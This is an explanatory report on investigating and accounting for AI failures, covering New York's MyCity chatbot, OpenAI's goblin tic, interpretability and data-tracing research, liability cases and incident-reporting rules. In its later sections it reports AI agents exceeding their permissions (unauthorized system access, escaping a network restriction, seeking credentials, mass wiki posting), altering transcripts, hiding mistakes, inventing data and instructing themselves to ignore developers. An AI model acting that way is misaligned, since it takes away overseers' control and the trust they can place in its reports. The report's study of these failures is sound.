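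New York City launched the MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners understand local rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was supposed to draw on more than 2,000 official web pages. In March 2024, the news site The Markup and its partner THE CITY reported that the chatbot was telling businesses to break the law. The chatbot said employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers.

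Mayor Eric Adams decided within days to keep New York City's chatbot online while staff worked on it. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) quotes Adams as saying of its problems, "we're gonna fix them", and promising the best chatbot system on the globe. An adviser compared the bot to MapQuest, an early online map service that also made mistakes at first. Shortly before the investigation came out, the city's small business commissioner told a panel that government must not lose people's trust "even one time".

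The city's web page already carried a mild caution. After the report, it carried a more prominent notice that the bot was a beta product and that visitors should double-check its answers and not treat them as legal or professional advice. The bot had no access to this change, and when The Markup asked whether it could use the bot for professional business advice, the bot answered yes.

The disclaimer's more serious weakness was that it reached only the business owner, while the people most likely to suffer from the advice are the waiter who loses tips and the tenant whose application a landlord rejects. They have no reason to visit the page, so better wording would not have helped them. Telling the business owner to double-check everything also removes most of the benefit of asking.

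Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the city's approach "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*. One can defend a short trial of an imperfect tool, and the published examples don't show how often the bot was wrong, because reporters and readers were looking for errors. But the city could have measured the error rate by asking the bot 500 common questions and having lawyers grade the answers. It could then have limited the bot to the subjects where it did well. Alternatively, it could have shown only links to the official pages.

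The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city later corrected some of the chatbot's answers and seemed to narrow the range of questions it would answer. Visitors eventually had to accept its limitations before using it. It stayed online in this form until a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, sought savings in January 2026. He called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at about half a million dollars.

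By February 4, 2026, the city had removed the bot and posted a notice that its "beta test has ended". The test had lasted more than two years, including about 22 months after the first reports of illegal advice. It ended because of an election and a budget gap, after a member of Mamdani's transition team came across the old news coverage. If the city had set a review date, it might have had to make the same decision in the summer of 2024.

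The chatbot was part of a larger overhaul of the city's online services, also called MyCity, on which the city had spent $100 million. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concluded that the project was poorly managed. New York has since passed a law creating an office to assess the risks of the city's algorithms and handle complaints about them. The office was due by June 2026 and had a budget for six employees, but a month later City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found no sign that it existed.

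### Normalization of deviance

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for the way an organization can come to regard a breach of its own standards as normal. Her best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for such damage, but each safe return made it look more acceptable. On a cold morning in January 1986, the seals failed, and all seven people on board died.

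*The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Embrace The Red, applies the idea to companies that gradually come to rely too much on language models' output, especially when the models act as agents. He starts from the premise that systems should treat a language model as an unreliable, untrusted component. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, shares the worry and asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection before it causes a spectacular economic loss. Rehberger's essay and the NCSC's warning aren't wholly independent, since David C thanks Rehberger for discussions.

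A rare fault makes this drift easy. Suppose an agent does something seriously harmful once in 5,000 tasks, and a company has a person approve each of its actions. Over 500 tasks, there is about a 90% chance that the reviewer will see no serious harm. The reviewer starts to look like a waste of money, so the company drops the approval step and expands to 50,000 tasks. It should now expect about ten serious incidents, even though nobody was careless at any single point.

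Outsiders often notice such habits more easily than employees do. Luu's *Normalization of deviance*, an essay about software companies, describes a pleasant and generous employer that lost perhaps half of its new hires within a year. People who worked there considered this normal.

A good reply to Rehberger is that all complex software ships with known bugs. A company that waited until it had removed every one would never release anything, and its customers would be worse off. Engineers rank bugs by how much harm they do, fix the worst and accept the rest. On this view, accepting a flaw is sound as long as the harm is bounded and somebody is monitoring it. The rare language-switching bug in Codex, for instance, was annoying but did not justify shutting Codex down, because a user could see it at once and ask again.

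The reply is right about flaws like that one, and it gives a fair standard for judging the others. MyCity doesn't meet it, because the harm fell on workers and tenants whom the city wasn't watching. The omissions in GPT-6.2 Astra meet it only where something other than the model's own report shows whether the work is complete. Whether prompt injection meets it depends on what the deployer lets the model do. The flaw is bounded in an assistant that can draft replies but not send them, but not if the same model can use a bank account without a confirmation step.

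The history of ordinary software is also less reassuring than the reply implies. According to David C, attacks through web forms peaked around 2010, when few websites had protected themselves. Safer defaults became common only after a decade of break-ins and leaked data, even though the flaw had a reliable fix. David C fears a similar wave of attacks if companies build language models into most of their products without planning for prompt injection.

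The idea of normalized deviance is most useful as a warning about what happens after the original decision. A company that was right to accept a flaw in January, when the agent could read ten people's calendars, may be wrong to still accept it in October, when the agent can send email for the whole staff. The review should compare the current system with the one the owner approved, and any increase in the model's access should trigger an early review.

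The organization should also judge near misses by the harm they could have done. For example, OpenAI's long-running model issued a command to stop every process, which did no damage only because it timed out. A reviewer who records that event as harmless makes the same mistake as the people who dismissed a scorched seal because the landing was safe.

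## What finding the cause changes

A team that keeps a flawed model in service usually hopes to repair it later. If Somani is right, finding the cause should make that repair easier and more reliable. A good test came in 2026, when OpenAI traced an odd behavior in its models to one part of their training.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the problem did not show up as a drop in any evaluation score, and a single "little goblin" in an answer could seem charming.

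The company first measured the habit in November 2025, after GPT-5.1 launched. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff were checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gives no base rate, so the words may still have been rare. A rise from 4 to 11 mentions per 100,000 answers, for example, is 175%. The company did not find the numbers especially alarming.

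With GPT-5.4, in early 2026, staff and users noticed a much bigger increase. This time OpenAI broke the mentions down by personality, a setting that lets users choose ChatGPT's style. The "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. If the model had picked up the word from a fashion on the internet, the mentions would have been spread more evenly across personalities.

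This didn't yet show that training was responsible, because the Nerdy system prompt told the model to be playful with language. But the habit had grown from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that a reward signal was encouraging it. Staff used Codex to compare answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning, some with a goblin or gremlin and some without. They compared answers to the same task because some tasks, such as writing a fantasy story, give the model good reason to mention goblins. The reward signal for the Nerdy style scored the creature versions higher in 76.2% of the datasets, whereas a signal with no preference would do so in roughly half. OpenAI doesn't say how large the differences in score were.

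The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it didn't explain why the model mentioned goblins without the prompt. OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The model had apparently learned from the reward to mention goblins even when the prompt was absent.

Reused data probably made this worse. Developers often train a model on answers that an earlier model wrote, which trains the new model to imitate any tics in those answers. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also showed that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

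OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward that favoured creature words, and filtered out training data containing them. A team guessing at the cause might have banned only "goblin" and missed other creature words such as "pigeon", or banned all animal words and blocked legitimate answers about frogs.

The published evidence is strong, but OpenAI doesn't report a full test, which would mean training the same model with and without the reward. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 after the Nerdy personality disappeared, but removing its playful prompt would have reduced them whatever effect the reward had.

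### The months between the first sign and the cause

OpenAI found the cause after GPT-5.5 had started training, too late to keep the habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins out of that model. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the mentions, though the habit remained in the weights. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who want the goblins back.

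About four months passed between the first count and the discovery of the cause. The direct harm was small, since the goblin references mostly annoyed people. But because of the delay, the same behavior appeared in another model, and OpenAI had to maintain a workaround even after it understood the fault.

The effect of a delay in finding the cause depends on when the next training run starts. Suppose a developer begins a new model every four months and each takes three months to train. If the developer finds a bad reward signal the day before a run starts, it can have a repaired model in three months. If it finds the signal a day after the start, the repaired model will take about seven months unless the developer abandons the current run. OpenAI abandoned a run in September 2026 after an agent escaped a network restriction, but few companies would do so over a fault as minor as a verbal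 tic.

OpenAI might have found the cause in November by counting the mentions separately for each personality. This is a simple check, and the company doesn't say whether anyone tried it then. Developers would have little time for anything else if they fully investigated every word whose use had doubled, but they could reasonably break each suspicious count down by setting, version and type of customer before deciding whether to go further.

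### Searching past conversations

The first goblin count happened because one researcher asked for it. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a more systematic way for OpenAI to notice problems that nobody has thought to test for. Reasoning models read old ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings permit this, and look for users who become more upset or frustrated during the conversation. The models then judge whether ChatGPT caused it, quote their evidence, and group similar cases.

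Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. In one, a user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete certain data, and ChatGPT wrote code that removed entire rows without asking first or making a backup. In another, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours.

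The method also detected known differences between models from conversation text alone, such as GPT-5's cooler tone compared with GPT-4o's. More capable models were better at this in tests on labelled conversations, where GPT-5 outperformed o3 and o3 outperformed o1.

Even when flagged conversations are twice as likely to contain a violation, most of them may be fine. If the rate were 1% in ordinary conversations and 2% in flagged ones, a reviewer would read 98 conversations without a violation for every two with one. Looking for a worsening mood is also a poor way to find faults that people enjoy. The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 did well on thumbs-up ratings, so a search for unhappy users might have missed much of the damage.

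What Sheahan calls diagnosis mostly explains what went wrong in a conversation. An engineer who knows that ChatGPT should have asked about the rows still doesn't know whether to change the prompt, the training examples or a reward signal.

### Features inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to narrow down the cause by examining a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. One tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Many features correspond to recognizable concepts, such as sarcasm or computer code.

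In 2025 OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad answers in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. They found a "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o by comparing the model before and after the harmful training and picking out the features that had changed most. But a feature can change a lot without causing the bad behaviour, and an investigator may not have a version of the model without the problem to compare against.

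Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, developed a method that needs only the faulty model. They give it the same prompt repeatedly until they have both a good and a bad answer. For each feature, they then estimate how much it pushed the model toward each answer:

attribution ≈ −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the feature's direction in activation space, and (a − ā) · d is how much stronger the feature is than usual while the model reads the prompt. The term g · d is how quickly the loss on an answer changes as the feature gets stronger. A lower loss means the answer is more likely.

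Suppose a feature is 2 units stronger than usual. If each unit lowers the loss on the bad answer by 0.2, the feature's attribution for that answer is 0.4. If each unit also raises the loss on the good answer by 0.1, its attribution for the good answer is −0.2. The difference of 0.6 makes the feature a possible cause of the bad answer.

This shortcut lets researchers screen about two million features without running the model separately for each one. It is an approximation, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the 100 highest-scoring features by steering (strengthening or weakening a feature to see how the answers change). GPT-5 graded the results.

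Researchers tested the new method on two faulty models. One had learned to give false health information and had become misaligned more broadly. The other sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The researchers collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers from the first model and 148 from the second. In both cases, the new method found more features that could change the behaviour than the older method, which compares two models.

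The same feature ranked highest for both misalignment and undesirable validation. It was most active on heated political writing, and strengthening it made answers aggressive and extreme, so the researchers called it "provocative". Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. A developer that had treated the two faults as unrelated might learn from this that they could share a cause.

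But an operator needs to find the root cause, which for the first model was the false health information in its training rather than the feature. The researchers already knew about that information, but someone who didn't could not infer it from a feature associated with "outrage" and "screaming". Weakening the feature permanently might also damage the model's ability to discuss politics, and the study doesn't measure such side effects. Somani's standard for an intervention would require that nothing else got worse.

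Steering might still be useful as an emergency measure to reduce the harm before anyone has found the training data responsible. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that strengthening an "assistant persona" feature that had weakened in misaligned models lowered their misalignment score to below 1%.

### Translating activations into text

Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly for a complete account of how a neural network works. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains that the team now concentrates on safety work that could be useful in six to 18 months. Explaining a network fully has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into readable text has been easier. Anthropic already bases some production monitors on tools of this kind, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough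 to be a primary safeguard.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these tools, the natural language autoencoder, which is built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy describes an activation in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about what the model was computing.

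Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped auditors diagnose several safety-relevant behaviours. It also revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. In a separate benchmark, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. They did better with the tool, and could succeed with it even without the model's training data.

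The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so a plausible description can still mislead an investigator. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods. An engineer using the tool during an incident would need to do the same, for example by removing the information a description mentions and running the task again.

### Tracing behaviour to training data

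Another approach is to look for the training examples that caused the model's bad behaviour. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* does this for OLMo 2 7B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its training data along with its models. The model had undergone preference training, in which it learns from pairs of answers to favour the accepted one over the rejected one. Afterwards it complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, if they came with a formatting instruction such as a 50-word limit.

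The researchers collected 150 requests that the model refused before preference training and answered afterwards. For each request, they subtracted the activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer, then averaged the differences to get a direction representing the change in behaviour. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they also subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted one, and ranked the pairs by how closely the result matched that direction. In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a crude or harmful request and the rejected one refused.

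Then they changed the data, trained the model again, and tested it on 120 other requests.

| Change to the training data | Fall in harmful answers | Effect on a maths test |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% | No drop |
| Swap the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% | Small drop |
| Remove all data from the four worst of 20 source models | 84% | No drop |

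The researchers removed the suspected cause and retrained the model, and the failure became less common. This is much better evidence of a cause than steering provides. Ranking the data cost about $30 in chip time, compared with about $320 for a rival method and $500 for having GPT-5-mini read all the pairs. A full repair would cost far more, because the $30 doesn't include building the tool or retraining the model.

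Dropping four of the 20 source models was the most effective change, but also the crudest. If the 20 had contributed equally, it would have removed about 76,000 pairs, many of them harmless. The ranking helped identify those four models, but a developer that records the source of its data could test each source separately without a probe.

Ai2 (2026) describes Goodfire's later work on Olmo 3, which traced part of another safety regression to individual training examples. The researchers could also predict some changes in behaviour before a full training run. One prediction concerned fan fiction in which characters kill fish by passing gas in a pond. Evaluations would not normally test for this, so data tracing can reveal faults that nobody was looking for.

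Other researchers have had much less success. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, studied several habits that appeared in a shortened version of Olmo 3's training. They used a range of methods to rank 25,000 examples by how responsible each seemed for a habit, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again. For most habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word like "feeling" or "concern", but removing the 10% that seemed most responsible didn't stop the model from telling people that their feelings were valid. Removing every bold marker from the training data didn't reduce the model's use of bold text either.

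Filtering did work in a separate test, where the cause was concentrated in one bad source. Rosser and Lee trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless ones, which made about 19% of its answers misaligned. When another model read the examples and chose 6,000 to remove, the rate fell to zero. Random removal lowered it only to about 14%.

The other results probably occurred because the model had already acquired those habits in an earlier stage of training. Almost any chat data could then bring them out, and most of them appeared even when the researchers trained only on coding problems. The researchers could reliably filter out only the habit of refusing harmful requests. Goodfire's main success also concerned refusal, so the two studies conflict less than they appear to.

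Behavior learned through reinforcement learning, like the goblins, is even harder to trace. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to strengthen a small model's planted habit of answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Because the rewarded answers were known, Nautiyal could check whether existing tracing methods found them. The methods did more than four times better than chance at identifying the relevant training steps, but so did choosing the steps that changed the model most, which requires no information about the habit. Attempts to identify individual answers gave inconsistent results across training runs.

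The model had only 1.5 billion parameters and an artificial habit, and there were only three runs, but developers should still be wary of a tracing result from a single run. Nautiyal also cites research that found sycophancy so widespread in preference data that filtering it out meant discarding much of the data. If the same was true of GPT-4o, OpenAI would have had no small set of examples to delete in April 2025, even if it knew exactly what was wrong.

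### Causes found without looking inside

The main objection to Somani's argument is that investigators have found many causes without any of these internal tools. OpenAI says it investigated the goblins using counts, paired comparisons and a search of the training data. An engineer found vLLM's formatting fault by building prompts by hand, and Anthropic and xAI identified harmful instructions by removing them one at a time. Automated tracing of failed agent runs is still unreliable, but these teams could change something and rerun the system.

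Anthropic also began with ordinary records when it investigated a more serious set of failures, described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In four cases, Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth in a set that this scan had missed. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, used a simple first pass to flag 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no further cases of similar severity.

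The configuration mistake explains how Claude could reach real systems, but not what Claude believed those systems were. Lindsey argues that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that models are getting better at solving problems without writing their reasoning down. Investigators can't recover unwritten reasoning by reading more transcripts.

Transcripts can also be false. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face relied on about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI's agents. METR, an independent evaluator, found that agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, and METR could not question the main model afterwards. Unreliable transcripts are probably the best argument for investing in internal tools, although nobody has shown that such tools would have explained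 the attack. The argument about costly rollbacks is weaker because most faults behind ordinary complaints leave evidence that engineers can check more cheaply.

Better tools also won't help much when a company knows the cause but has no fix, as with prompt injection, or can't fix it in time, as with the goblins in GPT-5.5. Knowing the cause then helps the company choose a workaround and plan the next model, but it still has to accept the workaround's drawbacks.

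Most deployers can't use the internal tools. A bank that rents a model has no access to its activations, and one that downloads a model usually gets the weights without the training data. Either bank can still save the exact input behind each bad answer, keep old versions of its prompts and settings, and rerun failures with one thing changed. The hypothetical help desk that retrained its model to correct the wrong fault could have discovered that the purchase date was missing by reading the saved inputs behind a few of the bad refunds.

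## Costs in trust, liability and reporting

A failure may continue to harm an organization long after its engineers have removed the fault. Customers may stop relying on the product, people it harmed may sue, and regulators may demand an explanation. Companies can resolve some of these problems quickly, as Anthropic did when it reset subscribers' usage limits after the Claude Code faults of 2026. The others are harder to resolve, and knowing the root cause helps with only some of them.

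### Trust after a visible error

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments with more than 2,000 people in all. In some of them, participants used application data to predict how well business students had done on their course. A statistical model made the same predictions more accurately. Some participants first saw the model's predictions and how far off each one was. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or on a human's.

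Participants who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. They forgave the human's errors more easily, although those errors were larger. People may therefore abandon a tool after seeing it fail, even when the alternative is worse.

People don't distrust algorithms from the start. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. In *Watch Me Improve*, Berger and colleagues (2021) found that participants relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they didn't know. Participants relied less on the algorithm only after seeing the advisers make mistakes, and the gap shrank if the algorithm visibly learned from its errors.

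Users often can't tell when an AI assistant is wrong. Shekar and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, showed 300 people answers to medical questions. Participants considered inaccurate AI answers about as trustworthy as doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the inaccurate advice. When users do learn that an answer was wrong, they can lose trust for a long time. Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023) had people bet on whether an AI system's answers were right. A few confident errors lowered trust, which then recovered very slowly.

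People can keep using AI tools they distrust. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of software developers, 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it, yet 84% used such tools or planned to. Developers who distrust a tool but keep using it presumably spend more time checking its work. That extra work falls on the customer and won't appear in the vendor's sales figures.

There is some evidence that explaining a failure restores trust. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues asked students to look for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with help from an automated detector. After seeing the detector make mistakes, students distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. But the explanation also increased trust when that trust was unwarranted.

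Pareek and colleagues (2024) compared several responses to an AI system's errors. Telling participants that the model had received an update restored the most trust, followed by an apology and then a promise to do better. Denying responsibility worked worst. The system was equally accurate in every case, so the differences came from the message.

These studies used short laboratory tasks and don't show whether a detailed postmortem brings customers back to a commercial product. They also give a company little reason to look for the true cause, since a plausible story may restore trust just as well. A customer should give more weight to results from before and after the repair than to the company's explanation.

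Organizations may find it easier to give users some control over a model's predictions than to explain its failure. In a 2018 follow-up by Dietvorst and colleagues, about a third of participants chose to use an imperfect model if they had to accept its predictions as they were, compared with roughly three quarters if they could adjust each prediction slightly.

### Liability without a known cause

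In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot, a passenger could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

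In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't responsible for what its website chatbot said. The tribunal rejected this and found negligent misrepresentation, which means giving false information, without reasonable care, to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money. It saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a company's website against another. Air Canada had to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

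In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong answer without establishing why the chatbot gave it. Air Canada submitted no information about how the chatbot worked, and it may not have been a language model. Moffatt had to show that the answer was false and that the airline had taken too little care over its accuracy, but not what caused the error. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply to most deployers that let a chatbot answer customers.

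A court in the US state of Georgia reached a different result in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. It also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent. Walters had suffered no loss, whereas Moffatt had lost money by acting on the chatbot's answer.

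A deployer's legal position weakens once it knows about a fault. If New York City had been a private company, it would have had trouble arguing in 2025 that it couldn't have foreseen bad legal advice from its MyCity chatbot, since reporters had published examples a year earlier. Foreseeability could also become an issue in the Hugging Face attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* mentions a reported investigation by California's attorney general, after 15 US states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence. A state could argue, without explaining why the agents behaved as they did, that OpenAI should have foreseen such an attack.

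A new European Union product liability directive may make it easier to hold developers liable for unexplained failures. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A court can presume that a product is defective if the injured person shows that a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, or if the company withholds relevant evidence. The company can rebut the presumption, but this will be hard if it can't explain what its product did. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as the cost of an airfare.

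### How contracts divide the loss

A deployer that has compensated its customers may want the developer to share the cost, but standard contracts for rented models usually leave the deployer with most of it. Under these contracts, the developer typically promises no particular accuracy and caps its liability at about the fees the deployer paid over the previous 12 months.

Suppose a retailer pays $5,000 a month for the model behind its help desk and loses $400,000 to wrongful refunds. If the contract caps liability at twelve months of fees, the retailer could recover at most $60,000, and only after showing that the developer broke the contract, which requires knowing the cause of the failure. The developer owes nothing if the retailer's own harness failed to pass on the purchase date. If the developer's router sent requests to the wrong servers, the retailer may have a claim, but the proof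 is in logs it can't see. A large customer may therefore gain more by negotiating access to those logs than a higher cap.

People who are harmed can also sue the developer directly. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US federal judge ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which supplies screening software to employers, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling didn't decide whether Workday had discriminated.

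### What regulators require, and when

The EU's AI Act places the main duty to report serious incidents on the "provider" of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants. A provider is usually the developer, but a company that has a system built and sells it under its own name also counts. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

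According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. This requires much less than finding the root cause. If a hospital sends a patient home on a triage model's advice and the patient then becomes seriously ill, the provider must report once it is reasonably likely that the advice contributed, even if nobody knows why the model gave it. The first report may be incomplete.

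The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. So a team that wants to retrain a model to test a theory would have to notify them first. The article is less clear about an emergency rollback, which serves more to limit harm than to investigate.

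It is unclear when the incident-reporting duty in Article 73 starts to apply. The original Act set August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable a few days before that date. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, along with most duties attached to them. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Article 73 is in another chapter of the Act, so it may formally apply already, but it has little practical effect until the classification rules apply. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists incident reporting among the delayed duties. The European Commission published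 draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025 but had not issued the final guidance when the amendment took effect.

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market in December 2027 will come under the high-risk requirements only if they are substantially modified later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not they are modified. Companies with other systems therefore have a small incentive not to repair an old, flawed one, because a thorough repair could bring it under the new rules.

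Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, have had separate duties since August 2025. Those with the most powerful models can follow a voluntary EU code of practice to show that they comply. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train very large models.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | What the developer must report about the cause |
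|---|---|---|
| Article 73, EU AI Act | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disrupted critical infrastructure | Likely link to the system at first, then a complete report |
| EU code for general-purpose models | 15 days for serious harm; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure | Chain of events and a root cause analysis |
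| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A short, plain description of the incident |

The EU code requires the most information about causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that the code's third draft required the chain of events only "as far as it is reconstructable", and that the EU had not yet described how to carry out a root cause analysis. Under the final code, a developer must update its report at least every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A developer that never finds the cause can therefore still comply, but it has to keep explaining its progress.

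SB 53 does not require a root cause analysis. Its reporting rules cover only "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Claude Code faults of 2026 fell far below this threshold. The law does not require developers to report most failures that annoy or mislead customers. Carmakers face stricter rules, as Waymo's recall filings showed.

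### OpenAI's undisclosed wiki incident

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the California law and the EU code. It lists investigations of serious incidents among the sources for the company's risk assessments. OpenAI (2026) published the framework on May 28, four days after its AI agents began posting on an outside website without permission. The company did not tell the public about the posts for more than three months.

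The site was DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in ten years. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the agents left roughly 17,000 posts there, mostly to coordinate on timed tasks. A moderator noticed in June and started deleting them. On June 21, visitors from OpenAI's network began browsing the site as a person would, and the editing stopped the next day.

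This suggests that OpenAI knew about the posts in June, but it acknowledged them only on September 5, the day after outside researchers published a reconstruction from the wiki's edit history. The company explained that it had historically treated misalignment, meaning model behaviour its developers did not intend, as a research question to discuss in publications such as system cards. It had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and disclosed it the day after the breach.

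The distinction made some sense inside OpenAI, where different teams handle research and security, but less to the moderator, who had to clean up thousands of posts without knowing where they came from. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reports that OpenAI has since conceded it is "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents.

The Next Web argues that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit cleanly into any of the EU code's categories, because it involved no obvious security breach or measurable harm. Even if it had fitted, OpenAI would have reported it to the authorities, not the public.

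### The September 2026 reporting framework

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's own disclosure rules, published on September 16, work. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it and assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, generally complex cases involving third parties, take longer. The company may publish an early notice before it finishes investigating, although legal and security obligations can delay the details. Employees who think the reviewers wrongly kept a case private can appeal to senior leadership.

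OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports. They describe models that hid mistakes or invented data, looked for credentials they had not been given, uploaded files to public websites, and passed messages between training runs that were supposed to be separate. In one case, an unreleased model wrote itself instructions to ignore its developers' messages, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.

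OpenAI says the six reports cover behaviour it had observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October 2025, about 11 months before publication. Both can be true if OpenAI noticed some incidents long after they happened. If so, the new deadlines address only part of the delay, because an incident can't be flagged until someone finds it.

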